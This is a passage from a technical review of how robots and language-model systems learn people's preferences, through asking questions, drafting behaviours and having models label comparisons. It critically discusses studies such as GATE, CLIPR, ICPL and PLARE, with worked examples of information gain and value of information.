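All four reasons predict a detour around the tablet, so the robot can copy that label from the demonstration without asking. It can't do the same for the candle and the box, because the reasons predict conflicting labels for each. If the robot acted on the most likely reason, it would label both scenes "straight". Both labels are correct only if that reason is true, so there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

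Two questions are enough to identify which of the four reasons is right: should the cup go around the candle, and should it go around the box? Each combination of answers fits exactly one reason. Two noes indicate electronics, for example, and a yes for the box alone indicates large, flat objects. The answers also label the two scenes.

The box is the better test because it looks like a laptop and differs mainly in that coffee cannot ruin it. A candle differs from a laptop in many ways, and a person might avoid it because of the flame, which had nothing to do with the original detour. A yes for the candle would therefore be only weak evidence about laptops, though it would still be the right label for candles.

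If the person answers each question correctly 90% of the time, two "no" answers raise the probability of the electronics reason from 60% to 95%. A "yes" for the candle and a "no" for the box raise the probability of the second reason from 20% to only 70%, so the robot should ask again before relying on it.

Even the tablet's label could be wrong if the list is incomplete. A person who took the detour for no reason would also answer no to both questions, and the robot would become 95% sure that this person wants to protect electronics. Asking about the tablet, which seemed unnecessary, would reveal the mistake.

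## Asking people fewer and better questions

The questions about the candle and the box came from a list of reasons whose predictions were already known. A robot rarely starts with such a list, but an LLM can write questions without one. Each question interrupts the person and takes their time, so it matters which questions the robot asks and when it stops. Much of the evidence comes from software that recommends articles, plans routes or generates pictures, because such software is easier to test with many people than a robot arm is.

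### Letting the model interview the person

Someone who says they like reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023, published at ICLR 2025), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had an LLM interview people to resolve this kind of ambiguity, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

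The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote each question from a description of the topic and the conversation so far. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question: made-up cases for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine; yes-or-no questions; and open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why. After the interview, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict how likely the person was to say yes to each new case.

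The study covered three subjects on which people disagree: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. It had 388 real participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes, while a comparison group wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. All the participants then judged the new cases themselves.

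Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every setting, though the difference for the moral questions could be due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions also did significantly better than having people label existing articles. Participants generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

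For email addresses, participants' written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about concrete cases is useful because people can be wrong about their own preferences until they see one.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could imitate the participants. It did this well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions, so results from simulated people are weaker evidence where preferences depend on values.

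### How much a question should reveal

GATE's prompt asks for informative questions but leaves GPT-4 to decide what is informative. A learner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses can calculate it as expected information gain, the average drop in entropy that CRED maximised when it searched for scenes to show people. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(h) - \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(h\mid y,q)$$

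with the entropy $H$ measured in bits. The gain is easy to compute for the four possible reasons behind the coffee detour: protecting electronics (60%), avoiding anything delicate or dangerous (20%), avoiding large, flat objects (5%), and never passing over any object (15%). Together they have an entropy of 1.53 bits.

If the person always answers correctly, a "yes" leaves only the second and fourth reasons for the candle, and the third and fourth for the empty laptop box. A "no" leaves the other two reasons for each object.

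| Should the cup go around it? | Chance of "yes" | Bits left after "yes" | Bits left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 35% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.93 bits |
| Empty box | 20% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 bits |

If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, the gains fall to 0.49 and 0.36 bits. Asking about the candle gains more because the answer is harder to predict. But the calculation treats the list of reasons as given, so it leaves out the candle's flame and assigns zero value to the useful check with the tablet.

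### Hypotheses from the model, questions from a calculation

Older methods for choosing questions asked people to rate or compare either items or predefined features. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that none of these methods could hold a conversation. An LLM can supply the features and word the questions, while a calculation determines which question to ask.

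*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called OPEN, in which GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that could matter to a reader, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. The ranking sets the prior over the features' weights. Every weight has a prior mean of zero, but higher-ranked features get a wider spread, because the researchers assume that people differ more about features that matter more. The spread for the $i$-th feature is proportional to $1.2 - 0.12i$. If the ranks start from one, the tenth feature has a spread of zero, so no answer can change its weight.

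Each question compares two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features, which allows 990 comparisons. OPEN picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with a sample article for each option. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so OPEN keeps a sample of imaginary people with different weights. After each answer, it gives more influence to those who would probably have answered the same way.

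About 40 real participants tried each method for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 *New York Times* pairs. Each method was scored on how much it improved predictions of these choices, with early gains counting more. OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 chose freely. Given the same answers, the Bayesian model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did.

However, Handa and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended questions, which they included as an upper benchmark, far outperform comparisons of either kind. This makes sense, because the answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, while a few sentences about someone's interests can reveal several preferences at once. Calculating information gain helps choose among comparisons, but asking a different kind of question may help more.

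### Starting from a description

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combined free descriptions with comparisons. In their main test, the person starts by describing the route they want, for example a safe and scenic weekend drive with no hurry. An LLM converts the description into weights for ten concepts, including speed, safety and scenery. Asking it several times gives a set $A$ of slightly different weights, which defines the prior for a description $\ell$:

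$$P(w\mid \ell) \propto \exp\!\bigl(-\beta_\ell\;\mathbb{E}_{w'\in A}\,[d(w,w')]\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of weights, and $\beta_\ell$ sets how much the LLM's suggestions count. Weights far from every suggestion get a low probability but never zero, so comparisons can still correct the LLM's suggestions. The software updates the prior by Bayes' rule, with the Bradley-Terry model as the likelihood.

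Simulated people answered the comparisons. After five comparisons chosen at random, a learner without an LLM predicted their preferences between routes with 79% accuracy, while MAPLE reached 85% to 88%, depending on the LLM. The gap narrowed as the comparisons increased towards 30. MAPLE learned the relative importance of the concepts almost entirely from the description, and the comparisons mainly adjusted the overall size of the weights. The learner without an LLM never received the description, though, so MAPLE's lead comes partly from additional human input, not only from the LLM's common knowledge.

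In a simulated household task, the results depended much more on the model. Mistral-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, reached 92% after five comparisons, against 82% without an LLM. GPT-4o-mini, which badly misread some of the instructions, reached only 83%, and behaviour planned with its learned weights was much further from optimal than behaviour learned without an LLM.

MAPLE does not choose questions by information gain. It scores a pair of trajectories by how close each possible set of weights comes to a tie between them:

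$$\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\,1-\max\bigl(P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B\mid w),\;P(\tau_B\succ\tau_A\mid w)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Suppose half of the possible weights strongly favour route A and the other half strongly favour route B. The person's answer would rule out about half of the weights and give nearly one bit of information, but this score would be close to zero. The score is highest for pairs that anyone would find hard to choose between.

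That probably explains why the simulated people in Mahmud and colleagues' study could answer about 64% of all the route questions but only 43% of those the score selected. The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose from the highest-scoring questions one that the person could probably answer, based on earlier remarks about difficulty. This raised the share they could answer to 58% and improved accuracy. The share was still below the 64% for questions picked at random, so much of the screening only made up for a problem the selection rule had caused.

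### A prior from other people

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its prior from other users instead of an LLM. Its method, CAPE, learns how an assistant should explain things to a new user. It first learns which preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of earlier users, then uses the new user's answers to predict preferences it has not asked about. The next question depends on the answers so far, so CAPE might ask about formal definitions if the user dislikes a conversational tone, or about humour if they like it.

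The table shows how well the explanations fitted simulated users after five questions. A generic explanation scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM chooses the questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Same LLM after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
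| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Most of CAPE's average score of 80.8 came from its prior. Assuming that every new user is average gives 75.5 without asking anything, so five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully contributed little of that, since five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. Bose and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which averaged 68.5.

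The LLM in the first two rows was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so its low scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. But Bose and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to ask about preferences led to a worse fit than a generic answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama often asked everyone the same questions. In mathematics, its next question never depended on the user's last answer, while CAPE's next question differed 39% of the time when two users had answered differently.

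A household robot could use the same method if it had complete preference profiles from many earlier owners. It would then need less input from each new owner, but someone would first have to collect those complete profiles from the earlier ones.

### Turning a short conversation into rules

TidyBot summarised a person's choices as a rule but did not check that the rule reproduced those choices. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that builds rules from a conversation and includes a check of this kind.

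CLIPR starts with a small set of example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which one the person prefers. If someone asks for a drink with a sandwich, the options might be iced tea, water and hot coffee. An LLM looks for differences among the options that could matter, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks the person about any not yet covered. When it judges that it has enough information or runs out of questions, it writes a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold, which later decisions use instead of the conversation.

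CLIPR also monitors how often its decisions are right. It considers asking another question when

$$\mu - a > \alpha\,\sigma$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the latest batch of decisions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation over all batches so far. In most experiments $\alpha$ was 1.5. If the person's reply leads to new rules, CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well on the decisions it has already made since the last change. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading replies, this check rejected 25 of the 33 proposed revisions.

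Thirty people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five initial questions about food and drink. Hyk and Saisubramanian then compared CLIPR with GATE, which bases its decisions on the whole conversation, and CIPHER, which learns from continual corrections. They used a fixed preference profile for all three methods.

| Test scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
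| 41 with new objects or circumstances | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

In the familiar scenarios, CLIPR's lead over GATE was statistically significant but was only about two scenarios out of 14. In the new scenarios, its lead was significant only over CIPHER. The researchers designed these to be harder, but all three methods scored higher on them, so they may not be a demanding test of whether the rules generalise.

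Tests with a simulated user covered more kinds of household task, with results averaged over four LLMs from 2025. CLIPR was right in 83.3% of ambiguous kitchen requests, compared with 64.0% for GATE and 75.3% for TidyBot's method. For putting objects away, CLIPR scored 47.8%, GATE 33.8% and TidyBot's method 35.5%. For fetching objects according to a strict ranking, the scores were 67.1%, 60.3% and 31.0% in the same order. Rules written by one LLM often worked with another, so people would often not need to answer the same questions again after a change of model.

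Hyk and Saisubramanian also report that CLIPR used up to 96% fewer LLM calls than CIPHER, which saves computing time rather than human time. After the initial questions, someone still has to tell CLIPR whether each decision was right. The benchmark tests took this feedback from known answers, but in a home the owner would have to accept or reject every drink the robot brought.

### When a question is worth the interruption

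Information gain can rank questions, but it doesn't tell the robot when to stop asking. PLGA asks when the entropy of its guesses is above a threshold, which takes no account of how much a mistake would matter. The value of information, an idea from decision theory of the 1960s, does take this into account:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(h,a)\mid y,q\bigr] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(h,a)\bigr]$$

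$U(h,a)$ is how good action $a$ is for the person if hypothesis $h$ is true. The first term is the expected value of $U$ if the robot acts after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected value if it acts now. The robot should ask only if the difference is larger than the penalty for asking.

Suppose the robot has to carry the coffee past the candle. Going straight when the person wanted a detour loses 10 points, and taking an unnecessary detour loses 2. There is a 35% chance that the person wants a detour, so the expected loss is 3.5 points for going straight and 1.3 for the detour. Without asking, the robot takes the detour. If it asks and follows the answer, and the answer is right 90% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.48 points, which is 0.82 less than without asking.

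Suppose either mistake with the empty box loses 2 points. Without asking, the robot would go straight, with an expected loss of 0.4, and asking would reduce this to 0.2. If an interruption counts as a loss of half a point, the robot should ask about the candle but not the box. An entropy threshold would treat the two cases alike, because the four reasons have the same probabilities in both.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) uses an LLM to estimate these quantities. The LLM assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and predicts how the user would answer a question in each case. For each possible answer, the method then prompts the LLM to estimate the probabilities again as if the user had given that answer, instead of updating them with Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule would guarantee that the updated probabilities average out to the original ones and that a question's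 value is never negative before subtracting the penalty for asking it. Prompting the LLM again guarantees neither, so the LLM can overvalue or undervalue a question.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, using benchmarks with known right answers. A correct answer was worth 1 point in a guessing game with 100 animals and 10 points in a diagnosis task with 15 diseases. In the other two tasks, the agent recommended flights or shopped online from a request with details missing. The score subtracted a penalty for each question, so it measured the balance between accuracy and interruption. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds tuned for each task and penalty. The largest gains, of up to 1.36 points, came when the penalty was high.

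Dong and colleagues describe their method as parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. But someone still has to put the burden of a question and the value of a good outcome on the same scale, and the researchers set both numbers themselves. In a home, the burden would change with the hour and the person's mood, and a wrong figure would make the robot ask too often or too rarely, just as a badly chosen threshold would. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer would not change the decision by itself but would make the next question useful.

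### Training a model to ask

Researchers can also train an LLM to ask useful questions instead of calculating the value of questions each time. STaR-GATE (2024) trained a model on simulated conversations, using those that made an ideal response more likely. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a similar way and then tested it with real people.

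They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. Software split each description into separate details, hid up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. Qwen asked a simulated user about the picture, then wrote its own full description $y$. Its reward was the share of hidden details it had recovered:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hidden details, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the description contains the $i$-th detail and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen attempted each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that request. Most attempts recovered the details that were easy to guess, so guessing them did little to lift an attempt above the average. Questions that uncovered details the other attempts had missed helped most.

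When the model was allowed one question per hidden detail, training raised its recovery of those details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask anything, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it generally asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

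In the study with 76 real participants, each person looked at a photograph, described it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |

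The trained model's final descriptions improved about twice as much, with fewer questions and in less time. But people read and wrote more words, because the questions and answers were longer. Counting only questions would therefore exaggerate the saving. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough. People may also have stopped because each question took more effort, and the study did not measure how demanding they found the conversation.

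Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer. But someone who has never thought about how a robot should carry coffee may have to form a preference before stating it. The study also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show how the trained model would compare with a larger model given a good prompt.

### Leading questions and missing ones

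An LLM that chooses the questions also chooses the topics, which could influence people's answers. Li and colleagues checked for this in the GATE study by comparing people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph. Similar shares of the two groups said yes to each test question, and Li and colleagues conclude that the interviews did not shift people's preferences.

That makes a large, general effect unlikely, at least after five minutes of conversation. But with groups of 20 to 30 people, the study could easily have missed a small one, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving the shares equal. Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This is useful if a question reminds someone of a preference they already had. If the question gives them the idea, the robot may record a preference it created, and comparing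 the groups does not distinguish these cases.

Questions can also miss preferences that matter. OPEN has ten features, CAPE uses fifteen criteria per task, and MAPLE's route planner has ten concepts. Any preference outside these lists effectively has a prior probability of zero. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that an LLM could propose new concepts, but leave this to future work. CLIPR takes its topics from the example requests, so if no example involves noise, it is unlikely to ask whether the person minds a noisy blender in the morning. Its monitoring can detect the gap later, but only after the robot has made enough wrong decisions to lower its accuracy.

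The best reply to this objection is that people leave things out too. In the study by M R and colleagues, participants had the photograph in front of them, but their descriptions still omitted details that the questions recovered. GATE's participant with the rule about .com addresses had also left something out. An LLM's questions can bring out such details, and an open-ended question lets the person add what the LLM's list missed. For example, someone asked why they went around the laptop might mention a cable that has since been moved, which yes-or-no questions about candles and boxes would never bring up.

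## Letting the model draft behaviours and label comparisons

Most people can say in a sentence that coffee should stay away from electronics. Few could say how a four-legged robot should move its legs to look happy, but they can usually recognise a happy walk when they see one. For preferences like this, an LLM can draft several behaviours and let the person choose. The LLM can also label the comparisons in the person's place, which saves even more human input, but the labels then reflect only the LLM's predictions of what people want.

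### Reward functions written as code

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write the reward function itself as program code. Their method, In-Context Preference Learning, starts by giving the LLM a task description and some of the simulator's code. The LLM writes six different reward functions. For each one, a simulated robot trains by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to learn to earn as much reward as possible.

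The person watches a video of each of the six trained robots and picks the best and the worst. The LLM then receives the reward code for those two robots, the values each part of the code took during training, and a summary of how the winning functions have changed from round to round. It uses these to write six new reward functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

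Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, which makes 45 over five rounds, and the final choice takes four more. The person's choices contain less information than that number suggests, because there are only 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six. Each round therefore gives at most 4.9 bits, and the whole procedure at most 27. A reward function with several terms and constants takes far more bits to specify, so most of the detail has to come from the LLM.

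### How much the person's choices added

In the main tests, the LLM was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a program took the person's place, picking videos by the task's true score. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward model from scratch, again using a program to answer the comparisons. On the seven hardest of the nine tasks, ICPL scored higher with 49 comparisons than any of the three did with up to 15,000. Yu and colleagues describe this as at least a 30-fold reduction in comparisons.

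The table shows the five tasks that real people also tried. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better. Each score is the best of five runs.

| Task | From scratch, 15,000 simulated comparisons | LLM's drafts, no feedback | ICPL, simulated chooser | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged runner | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid runner | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
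| Shadow robot hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The second column of scores comes from 30 reward functions per run that GPT-4 wrote without any feedback. On every task, the best of these already scored higher than the method that used 15,000 comparisons, so most of the reduction in human input comes from GPT-4's ability to write reward code, and the choices add a smaller improvement. Even without the revisions, a person would still have to find the best of the 30 drafts.

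GPT-4 may also have seen reward code for these public benchmarks during training. Yu and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because feedback improved on the first drafts. That is a fair point about the later drafts, but memorisation could still explain why the first ones were so good.

Five volunteers then did the choosing, with GPT-4o as the LLM. Yu and colleagues report that scores were on average 18.4% higher than without feedback, compared with 27.4% for the simulated chooser. Much of the 18.4% comes from the drone task, where scores are so close to zero that a tiny change counts as a 55% improvement. Those scores varied between runs by more than ten times that change. The other four tasks improved by 8.7% on average, and two of them by about 1% each. The scores without feedback are those from the GPT-4 experiments, so the change of model may also explain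 part of the gain.

No volunteers used the methods that learn from scratch, so the 30-fold reduction was measured only with a simulated chooser that never makes mistakes. The researchers also left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow changing commands, because people could not tell from a video whether it was obeying.

Human choice is most useful when no formula can judge the task. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how volunteers taught a humanoid to jump like a real person. The LLM's drafts tended to produce an odd jump, with the robot lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. A program that measured height off the ground would have accepted it. One volunteer instead picked a video in which the robot never left the ground but seemed to be trying to use both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body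 before it jumped.

Seventeen of 20 other people preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback, a majority unlikely to be chance. But all 20 saw the same pair of videos, so the vote doesn't show how often other volunteers would manage to teach a good jump.

ICPL reduces the number of comparisons people have to make, but not the time they spend waiting. Robots have to train on six new reward functions in every round, and the volunteers waited several hours before they could give more feedback. That wait may suit an engineer designing a robot's movements, but not someone who wants the robot in their living room to walk more gently.

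### A walking style from four examples

Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, avoided the wait by training the robot in advance. Their method, LGPL, describes a walking style with five numbers: a target speed, a target pitch (how far the body tilts forwards or backwards), and one number for each of three gaits. The reward is

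$$r_\omega(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\alpha_j\,\phi_j(s,a,\omega_j)$$

where $\omega$ is the list of five numbers, $\phi_j$ measures how well the robot's state $s$ and action $a$ match the $j$-th number, and $\alpha_j$ sets how much that match counts. For pitch, $\phi_j$ is the squared difference between the actual and the target tilt. In the coffee task, the robot had to learn how much each feature mattered to the person. Here the $\alpha_j$ are fixed, and the robot has to learn which targets the person has in mind. Before anyone uses it, the robot learns to walk well for any $\omega$, so it can change its style immediately.

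A person asks for a style in words, such as "happy". GPT-4 suggests several candidates, using a prompt that includes a few examples of styles and their numbers. For "happy", it suggested trotting and bounding at various speeds and pitches. The robot performs the candidates, the person ranks them, and the software uses the Bradley-Terry model to find the $\omega$ that best explains the ranking. The result can lie between or beyond GPT-4's suggestions, so the ranking can correct them.

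Clark and colleagues count each gait that the person watches and ranks as one query, so "as few as four queries" means ranking four gaits, which settles six comparisons. The software also cuts each recording into short overlapping pieces and assumes that the person's preference between two gaits holds for every pair of pieces from them. This gives it many more comparisons to train on, but no more information, because four gaits have only 24 possible orders and one ranking therefore carries at most 4.6 bits.

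In simulation, an expert chose the true numbers for five moods, and a program ranked the gaits accordingly. The average squared error was 0.223 for LGPL, 0.455 when the program ranked random gaits, and 0.821 when GPT-4 set the numbers without any ranking. The paper's introduction says LGPL reduced the error by 53% and 62% relative to these two alternatives, but the reductions calculated from these errors are 51% and 73%. Clark and colleagues tested rankings of four, eight and twelve gaits. They did not measure how many random gaits a person would have to rank to match LGPL, so their results don't give a ratio like ICPL's.

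Real people took part in two studies. In the first, eleven participants watched gaits from the simulated experiment and chose LGPL's about 76% of the time. In the second, five participants each described two moods of their own and ranked four gaits for each. They rated how well each method captured the mood on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 sets the numbers | 3.9 |
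| GPT-4 sets the numbers, then revises them after spoken or written feedback | 4.2 |
| Person ranks four random gaits | 4.0 |
| Person ranks four of GPT-4's gaits (LGPL) | 5.5 |

Neither GPT-4's suggestions nor four rankings did well alone, and combining them worked clearly better in this small group. Further instructions in words helped only a little. Someone who can see that a gait is wrong may not know that the robot should pace instead of trot.

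Clark and colleagues also let GPT-4 rank its own suggestions. The resulting gaits scored 3.90 in the study with eleven participants, compared with 5.46 for LGPL and 4.33 for GPT-4's suggestion without ranking. One would expect this if the rankings came from the same prior as the suggestions, because they would then add no information about the style the person wanted.

### GPT-3 as the source of reward

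Letting an LLM judge behaviour in the person's place goes back to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. A survey, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), identifies this work as the first to use an LLM to design rewards for reinforcement learning.

Their agents played text-based games rather than controlling robots. Before training, the user gives a few examples of good and bad behaviour or describes the goal. After each attempt, the software turns what happened into text and asks GPT-3 whether it meets the user's goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The user does nothing more during training.

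Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-3's labels with their own definitions. For example, they defined a stubborn negotiator as an agent that keeps repeating the same proposal. The alternative in the table is a small model trained on the same examples or, where there were no examples, GPT-3 without the description of the goal.

| Task | What the user supplied | GPT-3's labels correct | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
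| Accepting or rejecting a split of money | One or ten examples | 91% | 67% |
| Choosing a fair or efficient outcome in a simple game | A description | 61% | 19% |
| Negotiating in a given style | Three examples with reasons | 90% | 50% |

The small model needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3. In the task about splitting money, the small model did about as well as GPT-3 when both had ten examples, and GPT-3 did better only when there was one example with an explanation. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by an average of 32%, so including it made up for much of the accuracy lost by giving one example instead of ten.

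Label accuracy can be misleading, as it was for the "versatile" negotiating style, in which the negotiator never makes the same proposal twice. The small model answered "no" 96% of the time for this style, and because about 70% of the attempts were failures, its accuracy was close to GPT-3's. But the agent trained on those labels did much worse, because it almost never received a reward to learn from.

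Ten people also chose a negotiating style, such as polite or ambitious, and labelled three example negotiations with short reasons. They rated the resulting agent 3.72 out of 5 for how well it matched their style, compared with 1.56 for an agent trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. The three examples therefore affected the agent's behaviour, but the study did not test whether they worked better than naming the style alone.

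### Labelling a robot's movements from numbers

With Kwon and colleagues' method, the user still supplied a few examples, whereas *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) needs only instructions. It uses GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of movements, then trains a preference predictor on the resulting labels. The predictor gives the robot a reward at every moment.

GPT-4o mini receives the movements as numbers, such as the robot's speed, height and tilt, and which feet are touching the ground. For each pair, it labels one movement as better, both as equally good, or the pair as incomparable. It is prompted to adjust its criteria to the stage of training. At the start, when every attempt at walking fails, standing up counts as better than lying down, but later the regularity of the steps matters more. The predictor therefore trains only on recent labels. With labels from the whole of training,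 the robot could not learn a particular gait.

LAPP adds the predicted reward $r_p$ to a reward $r_E$ that engineers have written for the task:

$$r = \beta\,r_p + r_E$$

with $\beta$ setting the balance between them. So the labels save people from making comparisons, but an expert still has to write a reward and explain the robot's measurements in the prompt.

Some labels will be wrong, and Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of them are random. If $\hat P$ is the predictor's probability that the first movement is better, training uses

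$$\hat P' = 0.85\,\hat P + 0.15 \times 0.5$$

in its place. This value always stays between 0.075 and 0.925, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a limited effect. Half of the random labels will be right by luck, so the formula amounts to assuming that GPT-4o mini is wrong 7.5% of the time. Jian and colleagues chose the 15% as an assumption, and their main results do not include a measurement of how many labels were correct.

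Those results do show that the robots learned the behaviour described in the instructions. A four-legged robot took 2.78 steps per second with the engineers' reward alone. LAPP raised this to 4.54 when the instructions were to step quickly and lowered it to 1.67 when they were to step slowly. Eureka, an earlier method in which an LLM writes the whole reward function, changed it less, to 3.06 and 2.38. When two robot hands poured from a kettle, LAPP raised the success rate from 92% to 99%.

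LAPP's most striking result is a backflip in simulation, in which the robot turned a full 360 degrees and landed. It turned an average of 49 degrees when trained with the engineers' reward alone, and 53 degrees when trained with Eureka. All three methods had the same help, including learning to jump first and training with a lighter body. GPT-4o mini's labels for a full training run cost about three dollars.

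A program can check these goals by counting steps or measuring an angle, and they mean much the same to everyone. Nobody needs to watch thousands of attempts to explain what a backflip is. The experiments provide much less evidence about a goal such as walking without frightening the owner's dog, since dogs differ in what frightens them.

### Labelling from images, and how often the labels are right

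Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of an LLM's labels in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. Their method, PLARE, shows Gemini the first, middle and last images from each of two recorded movements. Gemini describes and compares them, and a second prompt turns the comparison into a label.

PLARE then trains the robot's policy directly, without learning a reward function. The training makes the actions in the preferred movement more probable than those in the other. Luu and colleagues avoided a separate reward model because its mistakes would add to those in the labels.

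The tests of PLARE covered four simulated tasks, with 10,000 comparisons for each. Gemini took about ten hours to label the comparisons for one task, while a person who needed ten seconds for each comparison would take about 28 hours. The recordings contained about as many failures as successes, so copying them gave a modest success rate.

| Task | Gemini's labels correct | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with true labels | Success from copying |
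|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70.0% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69.4% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 80.7% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 39.1% |
| Open a safe door | 70.0% | 70.9% | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| Average | 72.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 51.9% |

More than a quarter of Gemini's labels were wrong, but they still provided about two thirds of the improvement that true labels would have brought. Accuracy alone does not predict the outcome. Gemini was equally accurate about the drawer and the puck, but its mistakes lowered the robot's success rate by only 2 percentage points with the drawer and by 18.5 with the puck, presumably because it matters which comparisons are wrong. Gemini's higher accuracy on the plate may also be slightly inflated, because it called 36% of those pairs equal, which could have left it with the easier ones. Luu and colleagues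 found that leaving out the pairs Gemini called equal made the robot more successful.

If a Gemini label is right 70% of the time, it carries at most 0.12 bits of information, while an answer from a fairly careful person, who is right 90% of the time, carries 0.53. On that basis, 10,000 of Gemini's labels are worth about 2,200 of that person's answers. That is still a large saving, since running Gemini is cheap.

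Model labels can replace human labels at this rate only if the model's mistakes are independent. If Gemini can't determine from three images whether the puck has dropped into the hole, it will mislabel thousands of pairs in the same way. LAPP's formula for random labels wouldn't correct these mistakes. Presenting each pair in both orders, as Tu and colleagues did, wouldn't catch them either, because it detects only inconsistent answers.

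Luu and colleagues also tried PLARE on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a banana and open a drawer, tasks they describe as relatively simple. With 1,000 comparisons per task and ten trials of each method, PLARE had the highest success rates of the methods they tested.

"Correct" in this study means Gemini agreed with the simulator's reward for completing the task, not with any person's preference about how to do it.

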